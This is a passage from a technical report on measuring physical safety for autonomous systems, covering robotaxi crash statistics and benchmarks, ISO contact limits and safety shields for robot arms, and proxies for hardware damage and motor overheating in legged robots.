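| Airbag deployment | Easy to identify in both records | Misses most impacts with pedestrians |
| Any reported injury | Includes people outside the car | An empty robotaxi has nobody inside to injure |
| Serious injury or death | Closest to the harm that matters most | Very rare |

Driverless crashes injure people less often partly because some of the cars are empty. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) found that someone was hurt in 28% of driverless crashes and 66% of crashes of human-driven cars. The share was 44% for robotaxis with people inside, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. Counting airbag deployments instead of injuries avoids this problem, because Waymo's airbags deploy whether or not anyone is in the car.

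Tow-aways are a poor measure of severity for robotaxis because companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even after light damage. In Jang's data, only the automated car needed a tow in 791 crashes, and the other vehicle did in 159, although the automated car was usually the one standing still. When Jang counted any tow as a sign of severity, backing crashes seemed to make up 10.3 times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. No severe backing crashes remained when Jang counted only tows of the other vehicle.

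### Disengagements

California has also required companies to report disengagements, which are the times during testing when the safety driver takes over or the software gives up control. The number depends heavily on how readily the safety driver takes over. If the software makes one dangerous mistake in 10,000 miles, a driver who intervenes only then records one disengagement, while a driver who also takes over nine times unnecessarily records ten with the same software. A company could reduce its disengagements by testing on easier roads, or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would make testing more dangerous.

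One alternative is to simulate what would have happened if the safety driver hadn't intervened. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) counts simulated collisions alongside real ones. In 6.1 million miles with trained drivers, the only collision in which Waymo's car ran into the vehicle ahead was simulated. This count depends on how the simulator models everyone's reactions. Once a company removes the safety driver, nobody can take over, so crash records have to replace disengagements.

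### Waymo's record

Waymo reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas. It excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car or its car was in a valid parking space, because police data also exclude such vehicles.

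| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 183 | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
| Airbag deployment in the Waymo car | 13 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 95% (92–98%) |
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |

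The crash counts are calculated from Waymo's published rates and percentages, and the intervals are calculated from those counts with the exact Poisson method, which Waymo uses for its crash rates. The intervals assume that the human benchmark is exact, so they cover chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not errors in the benchmark, which could be larger.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals. Their study of the first 7.1 million miles found 55% fewer police-reported crashes and 80% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash, and found the largest reduction at junctions. In the current data, Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, compared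 with 404 expected from the human benchmark, and 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with 169 expected.

Teoh and colleagues provide a more independent check, though they rely on Waymo's mileage figures. They estimate that Waymo's rate of possibly police-reportable crashes from 2021 to 2024 was 0.32 times the human rate, with a 95% interval of 0.25 to 0.40.

Insurance claims give a similar result. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with drivers of newer cars with modern driver assistance.

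### One fleet, many rates

In Teoh and colleagues' data, the crash figures depend heavily on which events are counted. Every Waymo figure in this table comes from the same 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024.

| Event counted for Waymo | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo's difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every crash reported to NHTSA | 7.4 | 4.06 (police-reported) | 83% higher |
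| Possibly police-reportable crash | 1.28 | 4.06 (police-reported) | 68% lower |
| Clearly police-reportable crash | 0.50 | 4.06 (police-reported) | 88% lower |
| Police-reportable crash with an injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% lower |

The 83% increase is weak evidence about safety because it compares every Waymo crash, however minor, with only those human crashes that reached the police. The count of clearly police-reportable Waymo crashes is probably too low, because some of the 39 "maybe" crashes would have reached the police. Teoh and colleagues included all 39 to be conservative.

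The choice of human baseline matters just as much. For the San Francisco area, Waymo uses a human benchmark of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues give a human rate of 1.27. Waymo's current rate there is 0.67, which is 90% below the first figure but only 47% below the second.

The figures differ partly because Waymo's benchmark includes the estimated 32% of injury crashes that drivers never report. Without that adjustment, it would be about 4.6. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from geography. Waymo gives more weight to the places where its cars drive most, and dense districts tend to have higher crash rates. Teoh and colleagues average over the whole urban area, including quiet suburbs.

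Waymo's weighting makes sense for estimating how many crashes human drivers would have had on the same streets. The adjustment for unreported crashes is less certain, because it applies a national estimate to individual cities. Waymo's rate is lower under either baseline, but a claim of "90% fewer injuries" depends on these choices.

Another error is to confuse crashes with crashed vehicles. Waymo cites 5.9 million police-reported crashes in the United States in 2022, involving 10.5 million vehicles, over 3.2 trillion miles of driving. That is 1.9 crashes, but 3.3 crashed vehicles, per million miles. A fleet's rate counts its own crashed vehicles, so 3.3 is the right comparison. Waymo's rate of 1.28 is 61% below that, but an analyst who used 1.9 would report a reduction of only 33%.

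The average human driver may also be too easy a standard, because the average includes drunk and distracted drivers. Teoh and colleagues write that a crash rate below the human one doesn't by itself make a deployment "safe". *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compares robotaxis with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco instead of the average driver. Waymo had a lower crash rate than the ride-hail drivers, while Cruise, which stopped driverless operations in October 2023, had a much higher one. The study covered only about a million driverless Waymo miles.

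### Tesla's robotaxi filings

Tesla's record is much shorter. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, counts 43 robotaxi crashes in NHTSA's data since July 2025. A safety monitor was in the car in 19 of them, and the other 24 were driverless. The fleet had covered nearly 2 million driverless miles by September 2026.

That is about 12 reported crashes per million miles, with a 95% interval of roughly 8 to 18. Waymo's figure for 2021 to 2024 was 7.4, under an older rule that required more minor crashes to be reported. On this crude measure, Tesla's driverless cars seem to crash more often than Waymo's did. Neither figure supports the newsletter's claim about human drivers, because most human drivers' scrapes are never recorded.

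Comparing injury crashes would be better, but Tesla has too few driverless miles for that. Two injury crashes in 2 million miles would be compatible with any true rate from about 0.1 to 3.6 per million miles. That range includes both Waymo's rate of 0.67 and the human rate of 1.49 from Teoh and colleagues.

The individual reports vary widely. Loynds (2026), in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*, describes filings for Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, half of them for cars under human supervision. They include contact with an SUV at 0.4 mph, a pothole at 5 mph and a crash with a passenger car at 53 mph. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists a Dallas robotaxi that drove over a pothole at 29 mph, and a passenger later reported seeking medical care. NHTSA's record classes it as a crash with a minor injury and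 hospital treatment, although no other road user was involved.

Companies may ask NHTSA to keep the written description of a crash confidential, and Tesla did so until 2026, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Without the description, a reader often can't tell what happened. Even a full description comes from the company involved. Jang examined 26 crashes in which the recorded point of contact showed that the automated car had struck the other vehicle. A language model reading the descriptions recognised this in only 7 of them.

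### A rear-end crash, a child and a remote operator

Suppose a robotaxi is waiting at a red light and another car hits it from behind. The crash counts in Waymo's data if it causes an injury or sets off an airbag, but it wouldn't count under an at-fault rule like those in some simulator benchmarks.

In Teoh and colleagues' data, Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often. These figures don't suggest that the cars provoke rear-end crashes by braking too sharply. The 40% figure is uncertain, because it rests on 13 crashes and its 95% interval runs from 65% less to 3% more often.

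In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run into the road from behind a double-parked SUV. According to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*, Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before the impact, and NHTSA said the child had minor injuries. Waymo had to report the crash within five days because the car struck a pedestrian. It counts as an injury crash but not a serious-injury crash.

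Braking removed at least seven-eighths of the car's kinetic energy, but none of these categories reflects that reduction. The crash was still a failure under passive motion safety, which requires the car to be at rest before contact. With equally hard braking over the same distance, the car could have stopped from about 16 mph. This rough calculation assumes the child would have been in the same place, but it shows how much a slightly lower speed beside a parked vehicle can matter.

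Motorhead counts five crashes that happened while remote operators were driving Tesla's robotaxis. In July 2025, one operator drove a robotaxi over a kerb and into a metal fence. In January 2026, another drove one into a construction barricade at about 9 mph. A safety monitor was in the car both times. Loynds notes that every remote takeover in the crash reports ended in a collision. Takeovers that end safely don't produce crash reports, so the reports can't be used to estimate how risky takeovers are.

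Tesla reported that its automated system was "verified engaged" in all five crashes. The order requires a report if the system was engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash, even if a person was steering at the moment of impact. The crashes belong in any assessment of the robotaxi service's safety, because the service relies on these operators. They are poor evidence of how well the software drives, although in four of them the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself. Teoh and colleagues recommend that reports state who or what was driving just before impact, and distinguish an operator who steers from one who only advises the software.

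### How many miles a claim about deaths needs

Teoh and colleagues' data on human drivers include 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one vehicle every 45 million miles. By the earlier rule for zero observed events, a fleet must drive about three times that distance without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is lower, and it must drive farther if it has any fatal crashes.

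| Fatal crashes in the fleet's record | Miles needed to show a rate below the human one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million |
| 1 | 215 million |
| 2 | 286 million |
| 3 | 352 million |

By this benchmark, Waymo's 271.3 million miles would be enough for a statistically significant result if they included no more than one fatal crash. Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles for such a result, and it reports deaths only together with serious injuries.

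The figures in the table are also minimums. A fleet whose true rate is half the human rate would need to drive about 900 million miles to have a four-in-five chance of showing that its rate is lower, because an unlucky run of crashes can hide a real improvement.

Waymo's mileage total combines many versions of its software. The total grew by about 100 million miles in the first half of 2026. At that pace, a single version would need about eight months to cover 136 million miles. The combined record shows how the service has performed over several years, but a new version may be better or worse.

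These records also can't be used to isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because they cover whole systems, including the sensors, the onboard safety filter, the choice of streets and the staff who assist remotely. To measure that effect, a company would have to run two otherwise identical versions on the same streets, one trained with reinforcement learning and one without. If reinforcement learning reduced injury crashes by 20% from Waymo's current rate, each version would have to drive about 530 million miles for a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. That is nearly twice as far as Waymo's whole fleet has driven without a human driver.

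## When a robot may touch a person or an object

A designer can reasonably count every contact between a car and a pedestrian as a failure, but that rule doesn't work for a robot arm, which has to touch a cup to pick it up. If each touch of a person adds 1 to a total that must stay at zero, the arm may not be able to hand the cup to anyone. Training under that limit favours a robot that keeps away from the person it is supposed to help.

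A robot may have to touch an object with one part of its body and avoid touching it with another. Robohub's *Robot reinforcement learning* (2021) describes a simulated arm that plays air hockey. The tip of the arm must stay on the surface of the table, but the rest of the arm must not hit the table. The method lets the policy choose only movements along the surface. Because the controller works in discrete steps, the tip still strays slightly. The researchers could make this error very small but not zero, so a rule about contact needs a tolerance.

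### Intended contact, tolerated contact and collision

Contact is intended if the task requires it, as when a gripper closes on a cup. It is tolerated if the task doesn't require it but it stays below a stated limit, as when a slow arm brushes against a worker's sleeve. Any other contact is a collision. One cost can express all of this if the designer sets a force limit $\bar F_{ij}$ for each robot part $i$ and each thing $j$ it might touch:

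$$c = \mathbb{I}\big(F_{ij} > \bar F_{ij} \text{ for some } i, j\big)$$

A force limit of zero between the elbow and the table forbids any contact. A limit of 20 newtons between the gripper and the cup lets the robot grasp the cup, but not squeeze it so hard that it might break.

*Motion Control of Two Mobile Robots under Allowable Collisions* (Tan, Ren and colleagues, 2023) defines a collision between two round robots as contact in which the speed of at least one changes abruptly. Tan and colleagues allow collisions that don't damage the robots, and point out that a bump in the right direction can get a robot to its target sooner. Their definition suits rigid machines but would be dangerous for people. An arm that slowly pressed a person's hand against a wall would not count as colliding with it, however hard it pressed, because no speed would change abruptly.

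### The limits in ISO/TS 15066 and ISO 10218

*Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (ISO/TS 15066, 2016), from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), sets limits on contact between people and industrial robots that share a workspace. One of its methods, power and force limiting, allows a moving robot to touch a person if the contact stays within certain limits. ISO has since moved most of this material into the second part of ISO 10218, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (2025). The new edition avoids the term "collaborative robot" because ISO holds that only a whole application, including the tool and the task, can qualify as collaborative. For example, replacing a foam gripper with a knife may make a harmless arm dangerous.

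The limits depend on how long the contact lasts and whether the person can move away. In *A General Safety Framework for Autonomous Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm, Balletshofer and colleagues (2024) distinguish the transient phase, the first half second, when the force peaks, from the quasi-static phase that follows, when the robot may keep pressing. The quasi-static phase matters mainly in a constrained contact, where the robot clamps a body part against something. In an unconstrained contact, the person can move freely, so this phase is negligible.

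The standard gives limits on force, pressure and energy for different parts of the body. This table shows the energy limits for blunt contact that Thumm and colleagues take from the standard's final draft. The last column gives the speed at which their test arm, with an effective mass of 4.26 kg, reaches each limit.

| Body part | Energy limit | Speed of a 4.26 kg arm |
|---|---|---|
| Face | 0.11 J | 0.23 m/s |
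| Hand | 0.49 J | 0.48 m/s |
| Lower arm | 1.3 J | 0.78 m/s |
| Upper arm | 1.5 J | 0.84 m/s |
| Chest | 1.6 J | 0.87 m/s |

Clamping forces must stay below the level that causes pain, which is a stricter limit than avoiding injury. Most contact studies use blunt objects and clamped body parts, and record when people start to feel pain. Thumm and colleagues find that these studies seem to confirm ISO's limits, but that the results vary widely. Some people may therefore feel pain below the limits.

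ISO puts the contact limits in an "informative" annex, so they are guidance. The annex on how far a robot must stay from people if it relies on stopping in time is "normative", so it is a requirement. ISO also says in the 2016 document that it expects the values for power and force limiting to change in later editions.

### From a force limit to a speed limit

A simple model treats the body part as a spring with stiffness $K$. If the impact stores energy $T$ in the spring, the peak force is

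$$F = \sqrt{2KT}.$$

Thumm and colleagues use this formula from the standard to convert energy limits into force limits. The stored energy depends on the effective mass of the robot, $m_R$, and of the body part, $m_H$. At the moment of greatest compression both are moving at the same speed, so for a closing speed $v$ the spring holds

$$T = \tfrac{1}{2}\mu v^2, \qquad \mu = \frac{m_R\, m_H}{m_R + m_H}.$$

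Combining the two gives the highest permitted closing speed:

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{K\mu}} = \sqrt{\frac{2T_{\max}}{\mu}}.$$

The standard gives a hand an effective mass of 0.6 kg. For a free hand and the 4.26 kg arm, the reduced mass $\mu$ is 0.53 kg, so the energy limit of 0.49 J allows a closing speed of about 1.4 m/s. If the hand is lying on a table, it can't move away, so $\mu$ rises to the arm's full 4.26 kg and the permitted speed falls to 0.48 m/s. With an assumed stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, the peak force is about 270 newtons in both cases.

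The robot's effective mass is harder to determine. The standard's basic method uses half the robot's total mass, but Thumm and colleagues cite work showing that this is wrong and that engineers should use the reflected mass, which is how heavy the arm feels at the point of contact in its current pose. For a 20 kg arm, the basic method gives 10 kg and allows 0.31 m/s towards a hand on a table. If the reflected mass is only 4.26 kg, this limit is lower than it needs to be. If the arm is stretched out towards the hand and its reflected mass is 20 kg, an impact at that speed has twice the permitted energy.

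The standard also treats any contact below 0.25 m/s as safe in its reduced-speed mode. At that speed the 4.26 kg arm has 0.13 J of kinetic energy, which is over the limit for the face.

### At rest before contact

A robot can avoid these calculations if it always stops before anyone can touch it. This resembles passive safety for vehicles, except that the person may be the only one moving. In *Provably Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation in Human Environments*, Thumm and Althoff (2022) built a filter, which they call a shield, that guarantees this for a learned policy.

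The policy chooses a new target position for the arm's six joints every 200 milliseconds, and the shield checks the motion every 4 milliseconds. At each check, the shield plans one more step towards the target, followed by a braking manoeuvre. It then calculates everywhere the person could be by the time the arm stops, assuming that no human joint moves faster than 2 m/s. If the arm can't touch the person before stopping, it takes the step. Otherwise it follows the last braking manoeuvre that passed the check. The arm starts at rest and always has a verified way to stop, so the guarantee holds at every step.

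The assumed human speed determines how early the arm has to brake. Braking from the top joint speed takes about 0.23 seconds at the published acceleration and jerk limits. A hand moving at the assumed 2 m/s covers about 45 centimetres in that time. The guarantee doesn't cover a person who moves faster than 2 m/s.

Thumm and Althoff tested the shield in simulation, with a recording of a person who walks up to a table and uses a wrench. In one task, the arm had to reach random positions. Without the shield, it had a dangerous collision in about 20% of episodes. With the shield, it had none. The arm reached the target in about 65% of episodes with or without the shield. Another 10% of the shielded episodes ended when the person walked into the stationary arm, which Thumm and Althoff call a safe collision. The remaining 25% ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way.

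In the other task, the person stood on the shortest path to the target. The arm trained without a shield still collided in about a quarter of episodes late in training and never learned to get past the person, while the shielded arm learned to go around. Stopping before contact can help an agent learn because a collision no longer ends its practice.

The unshielded policy may have been a weak comparison. The reward was −1 for every step before the target, and a collision ended the episode, so colliding early could in principle earn a higher total reward than a longer episode, just as falling could for the robot on the stairs. Thumm and Althoff also tried a large collision penalty, but it didn't improve training. They report collisions and successes but not how often the shield intervened, so readers can't tell how much the trained policy depended on it.

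Stopping first also rules out some useful tasks. *Human-Robot Gym* (2023), a set of simulated tasks for people and robots working together, includes the same kind of shield, but its designers found a full stop too restrictive for handovers and added a mode in which the robot slows to 5 millimetres per second before contact. At that speed, the 4.26 kg arm's kinetic energy is about 1/9,000 of the limit for blunt contact with a hand, so the arm could move much faster without exceeding that limit.

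### A limit on energy at contact

In *Energy Tank-based Control Framework for Satisfying the ISO/TS 15066 Constraint*, Benzi, Ferraguti and Secchi (2023) argue that the usual way of applying ISO/TS 15066 makes robots slow. Their controller, which they tested in simulation, limits the robot's energy directly. Thumm and colleagues object that controllers of this kind don't account for where the person is or what type of contact is possible, so they must be designed for the worst case.

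Thumm and colleagues' shield, SARA, calculates where the person could be and allows contact if the arm's energy is low enough for the body part it might hit. It also checks whether the arm could trap that part against the table or between two of its links. Trapping is impossible if the gap is wider than the body part, or if every point of the link is moving away from the surface. Otherwise the shield applies the stricter limits for a trapped body part.

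Thumm and colleagues recorded the movements of six people as each did five tasks, such as stacking blocks and driving screws, for three minutes beside a stationary robot arm. They then simulated the arm moving between two places on the table under different rules, and measured how much of its path it completed compared with an arm that ignored people.

| Rule, with a blunt tool | Path completed |
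|---|---|
| Stop if anyone is within 1.17 m of the base | 6.8% |
| Never exceed 0.25 m/s | 38.5% |
| Stop at the last safe moment | 59.2% |
| Slow to 0.25 m/s if anyone is within 0.73 m of the base | 64.5% |
| Limit energy, always assuming that trapping is possible | 82.3% |
| Limit speed according to reflected mass | 83.4% |
| Limit energy, with a check for trapping (SARA) | 92.6% |

Thumm and Althoff's 2022 method is the one that stops at the last safe moment. The gap was similar on a real arm, with 93.7% for SARA and 55.9% for stopping first. These percentages combine how often a shield intervenes and how much it slows the arm, and Thumm and colleagues don't report the two separately. The arm also followed a fixed path. A learned policy might do better by avoiding places where the shield slows it, or worse by approaching people more often.

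It is odd that checking for trapping helps with a blunt tool, because the limits for blunt tools are the same for free and trapped body parts. This may be because SARA treats body parts that might touch each other as a single part with the lowest limit of the group. Without the check, it would apply that lower limit all the time.

Thumm and colleagues also measured clamping forces on a real robot arm, five times for each combination of four tool shapes and five body parts, and none of the 100 measurements exceeded the limit. To test free contact, they had the arm strike a pendulum and used the height of its swing to calculate the energy it received. This energy never exceeded the limit they had set. An impact may transfer only part of the arm's energy, so the arm could have had more energy than the pendulum received, although they say it couldn't. Even a perfectly elastic impact would give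 the lightest pendulum, at 1.1 kg, only about two thirds of the arm's energy. The test therefore supports a limit on the energy passed to the pendulum, but not on the energy of the arm.

Neither shield prevents pain if the person moves into the robot. SARA allows for people approaching at up to 1.6 m/s when it predicts where they could be, but its energy limits assume that they don't actively move into a harmful contact. In the spring model, a free hand that hits a stationary 4.26 kg arm at 1.6 m/s stores about 0.67 J in the contact, more than the blunt limit of 0.49 J. If the arm is moving towards the hand at its permitted 0.48 m/s, the contact stores about 1.1 J.

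### A sharp tool, a trapped hand and a child

The ISO limits assume blunt contact. For sharp tools, Thumm and colleagues use skin-damage experiments on dewclaws, which they assume resemble human skin. The table gives their energy limits for a hand, with the corresponding speed of the 4.26 kg arm in brackets.

| Shape | Trapped hand | Free hand |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 0.49 J (0.48 m/s) | 0.49 J (0.48 m/s) |
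| Sheet | 0.11 J (0.23 m/s) | 0.9 J (0.65 m/s) |
| Wedge | 0.05 J (0.15 m/s) | 2.0 J (0.97 m/s) |
| Edge | 0.02 J (0.10 m/s) | 0.375 J (0.42 m/s) |

An arm moving at 0.25 m/s with an edged tool has almost seven times the energy permitted for a trapped hand. For a free hand, the table allows four times as much energy with a wedge as with a blunt surface. The wedge limit is higher because it comes from tests of skin injury, while the blunt limit comes from ISO's limits, which are based on pain. A robot that meets the wedge limit may therefore avoid cutting the hand but still hurt it. Anyone who claims that a robot's contact is safe should state whether the limit refers to pain or injury.

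A trapped hand also needs protection after the initial impact. An arm that has come to rest against the hand has no kinetic energy, but its motors can keep pushing, so an energy limit doesn't restrict the clamping force. Stopping the arm may leave the hand trapped. Thumm and colleagues limit only the initial impact and leave the choice of reaction to the designer. In their tests, a force sensor triggered a reaction within 100 milliseconds, well inside the half-second transient phase.

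The standard gives no limits for children. ISO restricts ISO 10218 to workplaces where the people near the robot are working adults, and excludes consumer products and service robots that the public can reach. An arm at the height of an adult's chest may be level with a child's face. Software that applies the chest limit permits about 15 times the energy allowed for an adult's face, and even the adult face limit may be too high for a child. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements*, a working draft numbered 25874, would set common requirements for industrial and service robots, and notes that people of any age or ability may use service robots.

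### Training under a force limit

*ContactRL* (2025) combines a learned policy with a 50-newton limit on the force of contact with a person. Its shield keeps the kinetic energy of the arm's tip below a maximum, changing the commanded motion as little as possible while still steering the tip towards the grasp position. The energy limit is meant to limit the force indirectly.

By the spring formula, the energy limit that corresponds to 50 newtons depends on the stiffness of what the arm touches. At 75 newtons per millimetre, the limit is 0.017 J, which the 4.26 kg arm reaches at 0.09 m/s. At 25 newtons per millimetre, the arm could have three times that energy. The designer therefore has to set the limit for the stiffest thing the arm might touch. This limit doesn't cover the force that the motors add during contact, which needs a separate limit.

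The survey *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (2025) cites other approaches, including reinforcement learning that varies the arm's stiffness and a force-constrained policy that helps people get dressed. A dressing robot may touch someone for minutes at a time, so sustained pressure matters at least as much as the first impact.

### Robots that fall when they stop

Both shields rely on stopping being safe, but a humanoid that stops may topple onto the person the shield was meant to protect. If a 35 kg robot's centre of mass drops half a metre, the fall releases about 170 J. That is more than 100 times the limit for blunt contact with the chest, although only part of the energy would go into the person.

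According to IEEE (2025), most robot standards assume that the machine is fixed in place or is stable without active control. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO describes the gap left by three existing ones. ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, excludes machines that balance actively. ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and ISO 13482 doesn't cover industrial workplaces.

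The new standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial robots that have to balance on legs or wheels. Novanta, a company in the working group, says in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that development began in July 2025 and should take three years. By June 2026, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots* was a committee draft, which the committee was still reviewing. DIN, the German standards body, lists a project, begun in January 2026, to adopt it as a European standard. The draft applies only to industrial workplaces, so it would not cover a humanoid sold for use at home.

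## Damage to the machine and hardware malfunction

A fall can disable a humanoid robot even if the robot doesn't touch anyone. A maintenance log might list a cracked head, a dead motor and a slip on wet tiles all as "hardware failures", although they have different causes and need different remedies.

### A stripped gear, a dead motor and an unfamiliar staircase

Agent damage is physical harm to the robot or vehicle itself. For example, a policy may make a robot stamp so hard that a knee gear loses its teeth. A malfunction occurs when a component doesn't work as intended, whatever the cause. A motor may stop in mid-stride because of a bad solder joint, even if the policy has put little strain on the motor. A machine can also do harm when every part works as built, because its design isn't good enough for the situation. A fall detector developed on flat floors may react too late on a staircase.

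Carmakers deal with malfunctions and inadequate designs under separate standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards from electrical and electronic systems that malfunction. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, such as when camera software misses a pedestrian in low sun. Both standards concern harm to people, so a worn gearbox matters only if it endangers someone. They apply to road vehicles, so robot makers can use them only by analogy.

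One event can fit more than one description. The stripped knee gear is damage caused by the policy, and it is also a malfunction once the knee stops transmitting torque. Thermal shutdown is harder to classify. *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (Ségas, Opra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, shuts down when any motor reaches about 86 °C. Nothing has broken and the protection has worked as intended, but a robot that shuts down halfway up a staircase may fall on the person behind it. In that case the design, which includes the policy that overheated the motor, would be inadequate.

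### What stands in for breakage

Common simulators compute the forces on a robot's parts but don't simulate the parts breaking. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) simulated more than 5,000 falls of a Unitree G1 humanoid. When the robot kept trying to walk as it fell, the peak load on its most overloaded joint averaged about twelve times the rated torque. A real joint might have failed, but the simulated one starts the next episode undamaged. Designers therefore train on quantities that the simulator computes and that they expect to correlate with damage.

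| Proxy | Damage it tracks | Damage it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Joint position limit | A joint striking its end stop | Overload in the middle of its range |
| Joint speed limit | Overspeed and some friction | High loads on a joint that barely moves |
| Motor torque limit | An overloaded motor | Impacts that load the gears from outside |
| Motor temperature | Overheated windings | A gear tooth that breaks in one blow |
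| Impact force | Cracked shells and broken sensors | Heat and slow wear |
| Ending the episode when the body touches the ground | Knocks to the body | How hard it lands, and all damage done while upright |

None of these measures gear wear. A gear can wear out over millions of steps that each stay within every limit in the table.

Some designers keep a running total of fatigue or wear for each motor. *SATA* (2025) gives every actuator of a legged robot a fatigue value, which the policy observes and the reward penalizes, to discourage prolonged high loads. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Health Aware Control Strategy* (2020) models wear itself, on a simulated motor shaft. Under full load, the shaft reached its failure value after about 3.4 seconds. The agent had to learn to make it last 9 seconds and use up the permitted wear exactly at the end of that planned life. Wear was therefore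 treated as a budget, like a motor's high current in the method described earlier. The method assumes that the rate of wear is known, so engineers would have to measure it for a real gearbox.

### A motor that overheats after nineteen minutes

*Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) points out that sustained overheating can damage a motor, but temperature changes too slowly to be a good training signal. Ségas and colleagues calculate that an extra 10 watts of heat would eventually warm one of the Go2's motors by about 20 degrees, but by only half a degree in the first 20 seconds. Training episodes last seconds, so a gait that will overheat a motor in 20 minutes gets almost the same temperature penalty as one that never will.

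*Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot* (2026) describes a policy trained with a direct penalty on overheating. The robot carried 3 kg for extended periods without any motor overheating. But it walked cautiously even when its motors were cool, which made it worse on steep slopes and stairs. *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* proposes a second policy that adjusts the robot's behaviour as the motors warm up.

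Ségas and colleagues instead penalized the temperature that each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept walking in the same way. They fitted a thermal model to two runs of a real Go2, each more than four hours long. On other runs, the model predicted motor temperatures with an average error below 1 °C. It needs only the torques and joint speeds of a typical stride, so a change of gait alters the prediction almost at once. If $T_i$ is the predicted final temperature of motor $i$ in degrees Celsius, the penalty is proportional to

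$$\left(\frac{1}{12}\sum_{i=1}^{12} x_i^{20}\right)^{1/20}, \qquad x_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{T_i - 40}{40}\right).$$

The high power makes this expression depend mostly on the hottest motor, which is also the one that causes the hardware to shut down. If all twelve motors are heading for 60 °C, the expression is 0.5. If one is heading for 80 °C and the other eleven for 40 °C, it is 0.88, although the average temperature is much lower.

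Carrying a 5 kg load at 1 m/s, the real robot overheated after 19 minutes under an ordinary learned policy. Under the new policy, it walked for 174 minutes, until the battery was empty, and its hottest motor stayed 14 °C below the threshold. The new policy was also tested in a warmer room, at 26 °C compared with 22 °C for the ordinary policy.

A simpler remedy, a larger penalty on squared torque, might have achieved much of this. In simulation with the same load, the ordinary policy's hottest motor was heading for 131 °C, compared with 80 °C under the larger torque penalty and 72 °C under the thermal penalty. Ségas and colleagues report endurance runs on the robot only for the ordinary and thermal policies. The squared-torque version might also have avoided shutdown, but by a small margin, because the thermal policy's gait with this load ran almost 5 °C hotter on the real robot than in simulation.

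The thermal policy also walks on straighter legs, which reduces the torque on the calf motors. The tests measured temperature, power and how well the robot followed commands, but not impacts on the gears, so they can't show whether the gears also wore more slowly.

### Constraints as Terminations

A torque limit is easier to train on than a temperature limit, because a violation registers immediately. In *CaT* ("Constraints as Terminations"), Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024) trained Solo-12, a light four-legged robot. They limited each motor to 3 newton-metres (N·m) and each foot's contact force to 50 newtons, and forbade contact by the knees or body. Further limits on speed, smoothness and walking style brought the total to more than 60 constraints.

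At every step, the method measures how far each quantity exceeds its limit, $c_i^+$. It divides this by a running average of the largest recent excess, $c_i^{\max}$, and multiplies the result by a chosen maximum, $p_i^{\max}$. The worst constraint sets the value of $\delta$:

$$\delta = \max_i\; p_i^{\max} \min\left(\frac{c_i^+}{c_i^{\max}},\, 1\right).$$

The method then multiplies the reward for this step and all later steps by $1-\delta$, as if the episode had ended with probability $\delta$.

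Suppose a knee motor applies 3.6 N·m, 0.6 over its limit, and the largest recent excess is 1.2. With $p^{\max} = 0.25$, $\delta$ is 0.125, so the robot keeps 87.5% of the reward it would otherwise have earned from then on. Ten such steps in a row would leave it with 26%. If the largest recent excess falls to 0.6 as the policy improves, the same violation gives a $\delta$ of 0.25, so the method becomes stricter without any adjustment by the designer.

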